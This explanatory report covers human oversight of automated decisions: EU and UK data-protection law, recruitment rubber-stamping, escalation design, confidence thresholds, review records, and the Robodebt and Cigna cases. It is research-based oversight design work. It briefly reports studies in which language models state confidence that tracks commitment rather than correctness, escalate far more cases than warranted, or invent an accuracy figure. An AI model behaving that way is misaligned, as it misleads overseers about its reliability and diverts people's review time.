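The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers the bank's loan decisions regardless of when the AI Act's rules take effect. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

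The word "solely" is a weak point, because a company could have somebody click "confirm" on each output and argue that the article did not apply. The Court of Justice dealt with a related argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused someone a loan based on a SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA for details, and it disclosed the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

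The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every instance. The judges were also concerned that applicants would lack protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. An applicant could not then get an explanation from SCHUFA, because it had made no decision, or from the lender, because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

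The judgment concerns a score that one organisation produces and another uses, and the Court did not define how heavily the second must rely on it. Some lawyers read the judgment more broadly, as the end of the nominal human in the loop. The same reasoning would also be a problem for a bank that runs its own scoring system. A credit officer who reads the file and reverses a fair share of refusals is hard to describe as merely carrying out the software's decisions. If she has confirmed every refusal for a year, the bank will need other evidence that she was deciding anything. The EDPS proposal to treat systems that people rely on heavily as though they were deciding alone rests on similar reasoning.

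Article 22 of the GDPR does not require organisations to keep a review record. But the GDPR makes the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, responsible for showing that it complies, so a bank that claims a person made a decision needs evidence that one did. The GDPR is also clearer than the AI Act about final responsibility, because someone who suffers damage from a breach can claim compensation from the controller.

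### The UK's meaningful human involvement test

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describing the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Organisations now have more freedom to automate significant decisions, but the limits are tighter when they use sensitive data such as health records.

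The articles divide the work as follows:

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement in taking it.
- Article 22B restricts the use of sensitive data.
- Article 22C requires the organisation to inform people about the decision, hear their representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result.
- Article 22D lets ministers make further regulations, including on what counts as meaningful involvement.

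The central test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* chapter is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who simply applies the system's result does not meet this test. Neither do the specialists who designed the scoring model, because they finished their work before anyone made a decision about a particular person.

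Human involvement is different from human intervention, which comes after an automated decision, when the person affected asks for a review. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards* (2026) explains that spot checks cannot satisfy the right to intervention, because the organisation, not the person affected, chooses which cases to check. Spot checks also fail the involvement test. If the bank's staff examine one refusal in twenty, the other nineteen have had no human involvement. Checking samples may still be a good way to find faults in the system, but it does not change the legal status of the unchecked decisions.

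Under the draft guidance, a contested decision should go to a trained reviewer who can see all the data the system used, considers any new evidence from the person contesting it and has authority to change the result. The organisation should record how the reviewer assessed the decision. ICO guidance uses "should" for expectations and "must" for legal requirements, so this does not create a statutory duty to record reasons. The organisation must answer the request within a month, or within three if the case is complex or the person has made several requests. The ICO also recommends monitoring how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may point to a fault in the system.

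The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May and does not appear to have published a final version. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Article 22A is law regardless of the guidance's status, and the ICO maintains that the article's wording clarified the position the regulator already took under the old rules.

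### Red, amber and green candidates

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke with about 30 organisations that used automated recruitment tools, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most thought the tools only supported their hiring managers, who looked at candidates' scores on a dashboard and selected people for the next stage. The ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

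In one case study, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open everyone's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated, even though a person clicked the button each time.

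The manager will read the answers of a weak candidate wrongly marked green and may notice the mistake, but probably won't notice if the tool wrongly marks a strong candidate red. The candidates who most need a human check are therefore the least likely to get one. By contrast, the ICO describes a recruiter who goes through every score and set of responses, has access to other material such as CVs, and then decides on each person. It considers that recruiter meaningfully involved. Employers must either meet that standard "in each decision about each candidate" or accept that they are automating decisions and provide the Article 22C safeguards.

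Thirty employers are too few to show how common the problem is across the UK, and the ICO's chapter on human involvement uses words such as "most" and "frequently" instead of counts. It does cite a survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. The exercise is useful mainly because the regulator looked at what managers did with the scores as well as what the employers' procedures required.

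The same standard creates a problem for employers with thousands of applicants. They bought the tools to reduce reading, and reviewing every candidate properly loses much of that saving. Many may do better to admit that the first sift is automatic and run a good appeals process, which the UK rules allow. Under the EU's AI Act, these employers would still need trained reviewers for a high-risk recruitment tool, however they described the decision.

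### Standards and rules elsewhere

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. Its controls include defining roles and responsibilities, giving staff a way to report concerns, and keeping event logs at least while a system is in use. An organisation may leave out a control if it can justify doing so. The standard does not require a reviewer to record the reasons for each decision. Certification brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, though vendors sometimes present it as a sign of readiness. European standards bodies are drafting a separate quality management standard for the Act.

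The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary and offers no certification. It calls for executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, for organisations to define and document their oversight processes, and for someone to be responsible for switching off systems that don't work as intended. It also calls for plans for appeal and override after deployment. The documentation it describes covers how oversight is supposed to work but doesn't record what a reviewer did in a given case.

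Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, links human involvement to the stakes more directly than the European laws do. A department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two, where effects are serious and hard to reverse. Departments must document the system's decisions and tell people how to challenge them. A senior official, normally an assistant deputy minister, is responsible for meeting the requirements. A department improves its score on the questionnaire by answering that it logs overrides, so logging them is encouraged but not compulsory.

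In the United States, individual states have made their own rules. California's privacy regulations give consumers a right to opt out of automated technology that replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment, and businesses already using it must comply by 1 January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision, which is close to the UK test. A business can often avoid offering the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. Separate California employment rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, far longer than the AI Act's minimum.

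Other states differ widely. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring and similar decisions, but it does not require human review. Colorado's 2024 law included an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 2026, so deployers there need to check which version applies.

### The instruments compared

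In this table, "explicit" means that the text contains the requirement, and "implied" means that an organisation could hardly comply without it.

| Instrument | Escalation path | Review record | Final responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | Absent for single cases; explicit for system risks and serious incidents | Implied for adverse decisions; absent for approvals | Implied: fines for provider and deployer, but no compensation rule |
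| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | Implied: two people verify each match, with exceptions | Explicit on who verified; absent on reasons | Implied, through the same fines |
| GDPR Article 22 | Explicit, at the person's request | Implied by the controller's duty to show compliance | Explicit: the controller is liable for breaches |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Explicit, at the person's request | Implied in the law; explicit in ICO's draft guidance | Explicit: the controller is liable for breaches |
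| ISO/IEC 42001 | Explicit for staff concerns; absent for single cases | Absent; only event logs are explicit | Explicit within the organisation |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Explicit: appeal and override | Implied | Explicit: executives |
| Canada's directive | Explicit at the two highest impact levels | Implied: departments document decisions | Explicit: a senior official |
| California privacy regulations | Explicit if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Implied | Implied: duties fall on the business |

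## When should a case go to a person, and what happens next?

The AI Act does not specify how a doubtful loan application should reach a credit manager, so the bank must design that route itself. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and describe escalation paths as specifying triggers, named parties and response times. They also found that researchers had evaluated human oversight mostly under simulated conditions, so much of the design still depends on judgement.

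### One case, step by step

Once a trigger such as the probation rule applies, the bank has to pause the case, mainly by stopping the refusal letter. If the letter goes out automatically overnight while the file sits in the manager's queue, the manager is reviewing a decision that has already taken effect. A pause can also do harm, since freezing a disputed benefit claim may leave someone without money for food. The organisation should therefore hold back only the harmful action and let the rest continue.

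The case then needs to go to someone with the authority to settle it. Seniority is not always enough. *LLM Performance Predictors* describes a content moderation system, built by Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), whose language model could answer that the evidence was inconclusive or that the policy did not cover the case. Cases with poor evidence go to senior reviewers, while gaps in the policy lead to a policy change or more training for the model. The bank needs a similar split. The credit manager can make an exception to the probation rule for one applicant, but if she makes the same exception every week, the person who wrote the rule should hear about it.

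The manager also needs the AI's recommendation, the income data with its date, the employer's letter, and a sentence in which the officer says what she could not settle. Without that sentence, the manager may re-read the whole file and still miss the open question. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. One of the main things the participants wanted was a clear understanding of their role and tasks. The groups were small and the task was artificial, but a manager who receives a file marked "please review" needs much the same thing.

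The time limit should depend on how much harm the delay does. Two working days may be fine for a personal loan but far too long for a blocked payment. The bank has to decide what happens if the manager is ill or does not answer. If the AI's refusal then takes effect, an overworked manager can confirm refusals without reviewing them by letting the deadline pass. It would be better to pass the case to a named deputy and tell the applicant about the delay. If there is no time to find anyone else, the default should be the outcome that is easiest to reverse.

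The manager then approves the loan, refuses it or asks for more information. The case returns to the officer, who carries out the decision and tells the applicant. The officer should also learn the reason for the decision, so that she knows which cases were worth escalating.

### Five kinds of trigger

The bank could use any of these triggers, and each leaves different errors undetected.

| Trigger | Example at the bank | Useful for | Likely to miss |
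|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The applicant is still in a probation period | Known problems; easy to explain and test | Situations nobody anticipated |
| Model confidence | The system gives its refusal a 60% chance of being right | Ranking large numbers of cases | Confident errors |
| Anomaly | The income data is older than the applicant's job | Unfamiliar inputs and sudden changes in refusal rates | Errors in cases that look ordinary |
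| Size of possible harm | Refusal would leave the applicant in much more expensive debt | Rare but serious mistakes | Small losses repeated across many people |
| Request by the person affected | The applicant disputes the income figure | Facts the bank does not have | People who do not know they can ask, or have no time to |

Of the five, only a request does not depend on the bank noticing anything, which is a good reason to allow requests even where the law does not require it. Requests are a poor substitute for the other four because they make the applicant responsible for finding the bank's mistake.

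Two automatic signals can also disagree about the same output. Chaturvedi and colleagues give the example of a clinical question that a model answers ten times. If seven answers share one meaning, two share another and one differs from the rest, the spread suggests the model is unreliable on this question. A separate check might compare the answer with medical guidelines and find that they support only three of its four claims. Comparing the model's answers with each other requires no reference material but cannot catch an error that the model repeats every time. The guideline check can catch such an error, but only if the guidelines cover the question.

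### Chow's rule and learning to defer

C. K. Chow's 1970 paper, the classic treatment of confidence as a trigger for escalation, analysed when a recognition system should decline to answer. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) also cites Chow's 1957 paper on recognising printed characters, a task in which a machine might pass an unclear letter to a clerk.

Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining to answer carries a smaller penalty, *c*. If the system's best answer has probability *q* of being right, giving it has an expected penalty of 1 − *q*. Declining has the lower penalty when 1 − *q* is greater than *c*, so the system should answer only if *q* exceeds 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the system answers when it is more than 80% likely to be right, so it would answer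 at either 88% or 96%. The penalty for declining can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so the bank could use a different threshold when its managers are busy.

The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of them, which people rarely have. It also cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly wrong.

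Chow's rule also assigns a fixed penalty to sending a case to a person, regardless of how well that person would handle it. In practice, some reviewers are good at spotting stale income data but bad at spotting forged payslips. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag developed in 2020, accounts for these differences. The designers train the system on past cases that include both the human expert's decisions and the right answers. The system learns to hand over a case when the expert is likely to do better. If both tend to make the same mistake, escalation would not improve the decision, so the system keeps the case, however uncertain it is.

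The data is hard to get, because the bank would need many cases in which a credit officer made a decision and somebody later established the right answer. That is often impossible for a refused applicant, because nobody finds out whether she would have repaid. The training also reflects the officers employed at the time, so it becomes less useful as staff leave or improve.

### Can a language model's stated confidence be the trigger?

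A deployer can prompt a language model for its confidence in an answer, which costs almost nothing and works even without access to the model's internals. The evidence suggests this stated confidence is useful but not a good estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

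Kumaran measured how often four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, stated higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one when answering without extended reasoning. The rate was 51% to 68%, depending on the model, the questions and the rating scale, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to the answer options were more reliable, at 62% to 80%. On one set of questions, Gemma 4 reported a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time, so no threshold could have separated its correct answers from its wrong ones. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also tracked later commitment more closely than it tracked correctness.

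*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that rewording a question about the same answer, without changing its meaning, could move the confidence score across a threshold. A bank that rewrites its prompt may therefore unintentionally change which applicants get a human review. The paper still recommends using confidence scores to decide which answers to check, as long as nobody treats a high score as proof.

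A separate model trained to predict errors can pick out wrong answers better than the original model's stated confidence does. In *Pinocchio* (2026), such a predictor scored 0.867 on a measure of this ability, where 1 is perfect, against 0.576 for stated confidence. In many cases the original model reported 100% confidence while the predictor gave the answer less than a 1% chance of being right, and all of those answers were wrong. Even so, a system using the predictor could act alone on only 27% to 35% of cases if it had to be 90% accurate on them, and the rest went to people.

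A model also has to use its confidence sensibly. In *Act or Escalate*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight language models decisions based on real human data, including loan applications, and asked each whether to carry out its prediction or escalate. They told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule had been on similar cases, then estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. The estimate was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Two models had estimates above 100%, which implies they would escalate most cases even if they were never wrong.

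Without the accuracy figure, most models behaved as though they were more accurate than they were. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan cases and overestimated it by up to 27 on some toxic comments. A bank that relied on the average would escalate far too many loans.

Instructions helped some models. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as an escalation and gave it more room to reason, its share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. Further training brought a Qwen model to almost 100%, including on a type of decision it had not trained on. But the prompt still supplied the accuracy figure, so the model had mostly learned to calculate from it whether to escalate. When they removed the figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Deployers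 therefore still have to measure how often the system is wrong on their own cases.

### What a review is worth

Even a perfect estimate of the error rate would not tell the bank which cases to escalate, because the value of a review also depends on the reviewer. The calculation needs six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the AI's output is wrong
- *d*, the chance that the reviewer catches the error if there is one
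- *L*, the loss avoided by catching it
- *c*, the cost of the review
- *f*, the chance that the reviewer wrongly overturns a correct output
- *M*, the loss if that happens

Without a review, the expected loss is *p·L*. With one, the bank pays *c*, still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, and sometimes loses money because the reviewer overturned a good output. The total is *c* + *p*·(1 − *d*)·*L* + (1 − *p*)·*f·M*. The review is worth having when this total is lower than *p·L*, which simplifies to:

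*p·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f·M*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > (*c* + *f·M*) / (*d·L* + *f·M*)

Suppose that catching a wrongful refusal avoids a loss of €2,000, counting the bank's lost income and the harm to the applicant. A review costs €15. The reviewer wrongly overturns 2% of correct refusals, at an average loss of €500 each. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors, the threshold for review is 25 / 1,210, or about 2.1%. If she catches only 10%, it is 25 / 210, or about 11.9%. The share of errors that reviewers catch has to be measured, and it varies a good deal between settings.

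Suppose 5% of the AI's refusals are wrong. With the better reviewer, each review prevents €60 in losses on average and costs €24.50, including the cost of the mistakes it introduces. With the weaker reviewer, it prevents only €10 for the same cost, so the bank would do better to spend the money on something else. This implies that worse reviewers should see fewer cases, though a bank still has to carry out any review the law requires. It also suggests that hiring more reviewers is a waste if they have two minutes per file and no access to the evidence.

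With a perfect reviewer (*d* = 1 and *f* = 0), the threshold would fall to *c/L*, or 0.75%. This is Chow's rule, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use the same formula. Following it would therefore escalate more cases than is worthwhile with real reviewers.

The size of the harm strongly affects when review is worthwhile. If a wrongful refusal costs €20,000, even the reviewer who catches one error in ten is worth using once the risk of error passes about 1.2%. It also matters a lot whose losses the bank includes in *L*. If it counts only its own, it will examine approvals closely, because a bad loan costs it money, and give little attention to refusals, which mostly harm the applicant.

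Bachar and colleagues tested a cost-based threshold on content moderation. They trained a model to predict errors from several signals, including stated confidence, and compared it with triggers based on a single signal. With GPT-4o mini moderating text, the combined trigger cut escalations from 331 to 148 and, they report, costs from $132 to $38. Accepting the model's decision every time would have cost $127.

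The dollar figures are too favourable. The formula behind them adds a cost for each missed error and subtracts a credit for each caught one, so it counts the same avoided loss twice. Counted once, the $38 becomes about $120 and the $132 about $220. The combined trigger still clearly beats the single signal, but it barely beats having no reviewers. This is unsurprising because a review cost 64% as much as an error, so even a perfect reviewer would be worth paying only for outputs more likely wrong than right.

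### When there are too many cases

The threshold works only if reviewers have time for the cases it sends them. Suppose it sends the bank's reviewers 400 cases a day and each takes 12 minutes, for a total of 80 hours of work. If the reviewers have 60 hours a day between them, they finish 300 cases and the backlog grows by 100. After four working weeks the backlog is 2,000 cases, which would take the whole team almost seven days to clear even if no new cases arrived.

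If the bank cut each review to nine minutes, the reviewers could finish all 400 cases, but they would probably catch fewer errors. Managers will still find this tempting because the backlog would disappear from their reports, and no figure for completed cases would show the drop in *d*. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to oversee the grading of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases.

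A better response is to rank the cases and raise the threshold for review until the work fits the hours available. The ranking should use the expected benefit of a review, not just the chance of error. A refusal with a 3% chance of being wrong and €10,000 at stake should be reviewed before one with a 10% chance and €1,000 at stake, if the reviewer is equally likely to catch either error. When reviewers are scarce, the decision to review a case should also take into account the benefit lost by leaving another unreviewed.

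Raising the threshold lets through errors that the bank has already decided are worth catching. Somebody senior should make that choice openly, and could instead pay for another 20 hours of review or slow the intake of applications. Review capacity also needs to exceed the average workload, because applications arrive unevenly and a team that is fully busy on an ordinary day can't clear the backlog from a busier one.

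### Who may suspend the system

Some problems are too large for a case reviewer to fix. If the credit manager overrides five refusals in a week because the applicants' income data was out of date, the fault is in the data feed, and other applicants have probably been refused without anyone escalating their cases. A sudden rise in overrides should therefore trigger an alert to someone who can switch the system off.

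That person should be identifiable by name at any hour, have a deputy, and not be the executive whose bonus depends on loan volume. It also makes sense to set different standards for stopping and restarting. An operations manager could have authority to suspend the system for a day on reasonable suspicion, while restarting it would require evidence that the fault was fixed. If stopping requires as much evidence as restarting, the system will keep running while people collect it.

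The power to suspend the AI system is of little use if the bank has no other way to process applications. Someone who knows that suspending it will leave thousands of customers without an answer will hesitate, perhaps rightly. The bank could prepare a reduced manual service for urgent cases and rehearse it.

A case may also have to go outside the organisation. The bank may need the provider to correct the system, and the AI Act will require the bank to notify the authorities of some risks and incidents. Applicants can complain to a regulator or an ombudsman, or go to court. Staff also need a way to raise concerns outside the organisation, in case the person who should receive a warning caused the problem.

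### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had almost all of these routes, and people used them for years before the government stopped the scheme. Its software divided a welfare recipient's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared for each one. According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, recipients had to disprove any discrepancy or pay. By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week.

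The flaw was using average income to decide what someone was entitled to in a particular fortnight, which the law did not allow. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing. A confidence trigger would not have caught this, since the software did the division correctly.

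Officials knew this before the scheme began. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, lists the warnings. In November 2014 David Mason, a policy official at the Department of Social Services, wrote that the method "does not accord with legislation". The department's lawyers gave the same advice, but the scheme belonged to another department, Human Services. LSJ reports that the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, found no evidence that anyone passed the legal advice to Human Services at the time.

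Social Services told Human Services in early 2015 that the plan might need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet no longer included that warning. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) later concluded in its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services while the two departments prepared the proposal.

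After the notices started going out, warnings came from many sources. In 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor and an internal help desk that staff were being asked to "ignore evidence that no debt exists". In early 2017 Kathryn Campbell, the secretary who headed the department, assured staff that nothing had changed in how it calculated debts. Taylor then wrote directly to Campbell to tell her she was being misled, The Canberra Times reported.

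In July 2017 an official at the tax office asked Human Services for an assurance about its use of tax data and told it to "cease and desist" using the data until it gave one. Unlike most of the warnings, this one set a deadline and specified what the department had to do until it gave the assurance. The department still resumed income averaging in August. The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that Campbell had caused the resumption when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be inaccurate. It also found that she had not responded sufficiently to public criticism and some whistleblowers' complaints.

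Recipients who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal sometimes won, and in March 2017 the tribunal explicitly ruled that income averaging was unlawful. Neither department had a system for spotting rulings that mattered beyond the individual case, so Human Services could lose an appeal and keep using the same method on everyone else.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent complaints body, opened an investigation in January 2017. According to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman by leaving the 2014 legal advice out of her department's response. The Ombudsman did not rule on whether the scheme was legal, and the scheme's defenders then cited the investigation as independent scrutiny. In this case, escalating to an outside body without making sure it could see the evidence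 made the scheme harder to challenge.

Lawyers could also leave a warning unfinished. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* describes advice from the law firm Clayton Utz that stayed in draft and never went to the secretary of Social Services, who said she learned of it only in November 2019. The government ended the robodebt scheme after the Federal Court found it unlawful late that year. By then, the government had recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

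The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would repair particular steps in an escalation path:

- Staff should pause debt recovery while someone disputes the debt, unless the law expressly allows it to continue.
- Within three months of receiving draft legal advice, officials should have it finalised or record why they will not.
- Significant tribunal rulings should go to senior officers, including the secretary of Social Services.
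- Frontline staff should have better ways to give feedback, and managers should have a process for responding to it.

These changes would have made it harder to lose a warning, but they would have done less to stop a secretary who received several warnings and carried on, or officials who misled the people responsible for checking their work. The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, but the recommendation does not mention a power to suspend those decisions.

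The later inquiries established that staying silent can be misconduct. The Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times, in some cases by failing to escalate a reasonable concern that the policy was unlawful. It contrasted them with junior staff who had raised concerns and "were not listened to". The Commission could not punish Campbell or her successor because both had left the service, and NACC found too little admissible evidence to refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution.

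NACC also cleared Scott Morrison, who as social services minister had taken the proposal to Cabinet. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that he was entitled to rely on his department's advice. That may be fair to a minister, who cannot check everything, but it gives anyone at the top of an escalation path a reason not to ask what the people below have left out. An organisation can counter this by requiring senior people to ask for warnings and answer each one in writing.

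## What should a record of human review contain?

A written answer to a warning, or a record of a loan decision, is useful years later only if it shows what the writer knew at the time. An auditor who finds only "approved, 9 March" in a loan file cannot tell whether the credit manager had seen the employer's letter or had authority to make an exception.

### The log, the record and the explanation

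The bank in the loan example produces three accounts of the same case. Engineers use the system log to find out what the software did. Auditors, complaints staff and courts use the review record to judge what people did. The applicant gets a plain-language explanation of the main reasons for the decision and the AI's part in it, without model versions or staff numbers. The bank should base this explanation on the review record, or the explanation may describe a review that never happened.

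An organisation cannot put together a good review record from the log afterwards. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, Phiri (2026) observes that many organisations can show that a clinician overrode an AI system, but far fewer can show what the clinician saw. Royce Priem replied that some facts, such as whether anyone could still intervene, exist only at the moment of decision. These are individuals' opinions, but the bank's case supports them. If the data supplier corrects the woman's income in April, anyone who opens her file in May will see the right salary and wonder why the AI recommended refusal.

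### The fields

Chaturvedi and colleagues found that research on language models often invokes human oversight without specifying who reviews, what evidence they use, or what authority they have to overrule. A review record has to include at least these details.

| Field | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Case and model version | Which system produced this output, and does the fault affect other cases? |
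| Output shown | What did the reviewer see, including any score or warning? |
| Evidence available | What could the reviewer have checked, and what did they open? |
| Reviewer and authority | Who decided, and were they allowed to? |
| Times opened and decided | Was there enough time for a real review? |
| Decision | Did the reviewer confirm the output, override it or pass it on? |
| Reasons | Which facts settled the matter? |
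| Escalation | What triggered it, who received the case, and what did they do? |
| Reversibility | Could the reviewer still prevent the harm? |

The record should identify the system's version because providers update their models and deployers change their prompts and data, so the system that refused someone in March may no longer exist in June. It should also list what was in the file separately from what the reviewer opened, to distinguish an officer who mistakenly ignored a letter from one who reviewed the case the day before the letter arrived. Finally, it should state whether the decision was still reversible, to show whether the officer was reviewing a refusal before it went out or hearing an appeal afterwards.

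Some of this is ordinary practice in medicine. A US Military Health System manual (2019) requires reviewers to date and sign each review, state their specialty and credentials, and give "a complete statement of the evidence and the reasons for the decision".

### A completed record

Two people reviewed the loan application, so the record has an entry for each. The details are invented.

| Field | Credit officer | Credit manager |
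|---|---|---|
| Case and model version | Application 20418; scoring model 3.2 | The same |
| Output shown | "Refuse. Declared income does not match data." Confidence 60% | The same, with the officer's note |
| Evidence available | Application form, income data from September 2025, employer's letter from February 2026; opened all three | The same three, all opened; phone call to the employer's payroll office |
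| Reviewer and authority | Staff no. 117; may override refusals up to €20,000, but not on income from a job in probation | Staff no. 032; may make exceptions to the probation rule |
| Times opened and decided | 9 March 2026, 10:12 to 10:23 | 9 March 2026, 14:05 to 14:31 |
| Decision | Escalated | Override: €12,000 loan approved |
| Reasons | "The letter gives a salary of €3,400 a month from 2 February. The data is from her old job. I can't lend on probation income. Is the salary right?" | "Payroll confirmed the salary and start date. She could also afford the €287 repayments on her old salary of €2,700, so I am making an exception." |
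| Escalation | To the credit manager at 10:23, under the probation rule | Returned to the officer at 14:31; reported the old income data to the data team |
| Reversibility | Yes; refusal letter on hold | Yes, until the bank pays out on 11 March |

If the borrower stops paying in 2028, an auditor can check most of this record. The auditor can ask the payroll office whether anyone called, and recalculate whether the borrower could have afforded €287 on the old salary. Unlike a note saying only "Salary confirmed", the manager's reason also addresses the risk behind the probation rule, which is that a new employee may lose the job.

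### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The times in a review record can show that a review was too short to be real. The best-known example involves PxDx, or "procedure to diagnosis", software that the US health insurer Cigna uses to check bills for inexpensive tests and treatments. The software pays a claim automatically if the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those that justify the procedure. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

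In March 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One of them denied 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. Former employees described doctors signing off denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". When denials are signed in batches, the average is a poor measure of the attention any one patient got, but even 12 seconds would be too short to read a file.

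According to ProPublica, Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. The company used it to track output, but an auditor could have used the same figures to look for signs of rubber-stamping.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. In its fullest reply, a July press release, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx covers about 50 procedures, that it pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically, and that medical directors review the mismatches. It did not give its own figure for how long those reviews take. The 94% is consistent with ProPublica's numbers, since 300,000 denials would be 6% of five million claims. In court, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph of the complaint that contains the 1.2-second figure, again without giving an alternative.

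The company reasonably argues that a mismatched code on a cheap test may need little medical judgement, and that a doctor can resubmit the claim with a different code. But patients had reason to expect more medical judgement than that. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a letter, signed by a medical director, that refused payment for a $350 vitamin D test as not "medically necessary", although the test had confirmed that he had a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

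### What courts and legislators did next

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that their plans promised decisions by a medical director. Cigna argued that doctors did make the decisions, because they used PxDx. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that reading of the plans, holding that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plans' plain language. At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

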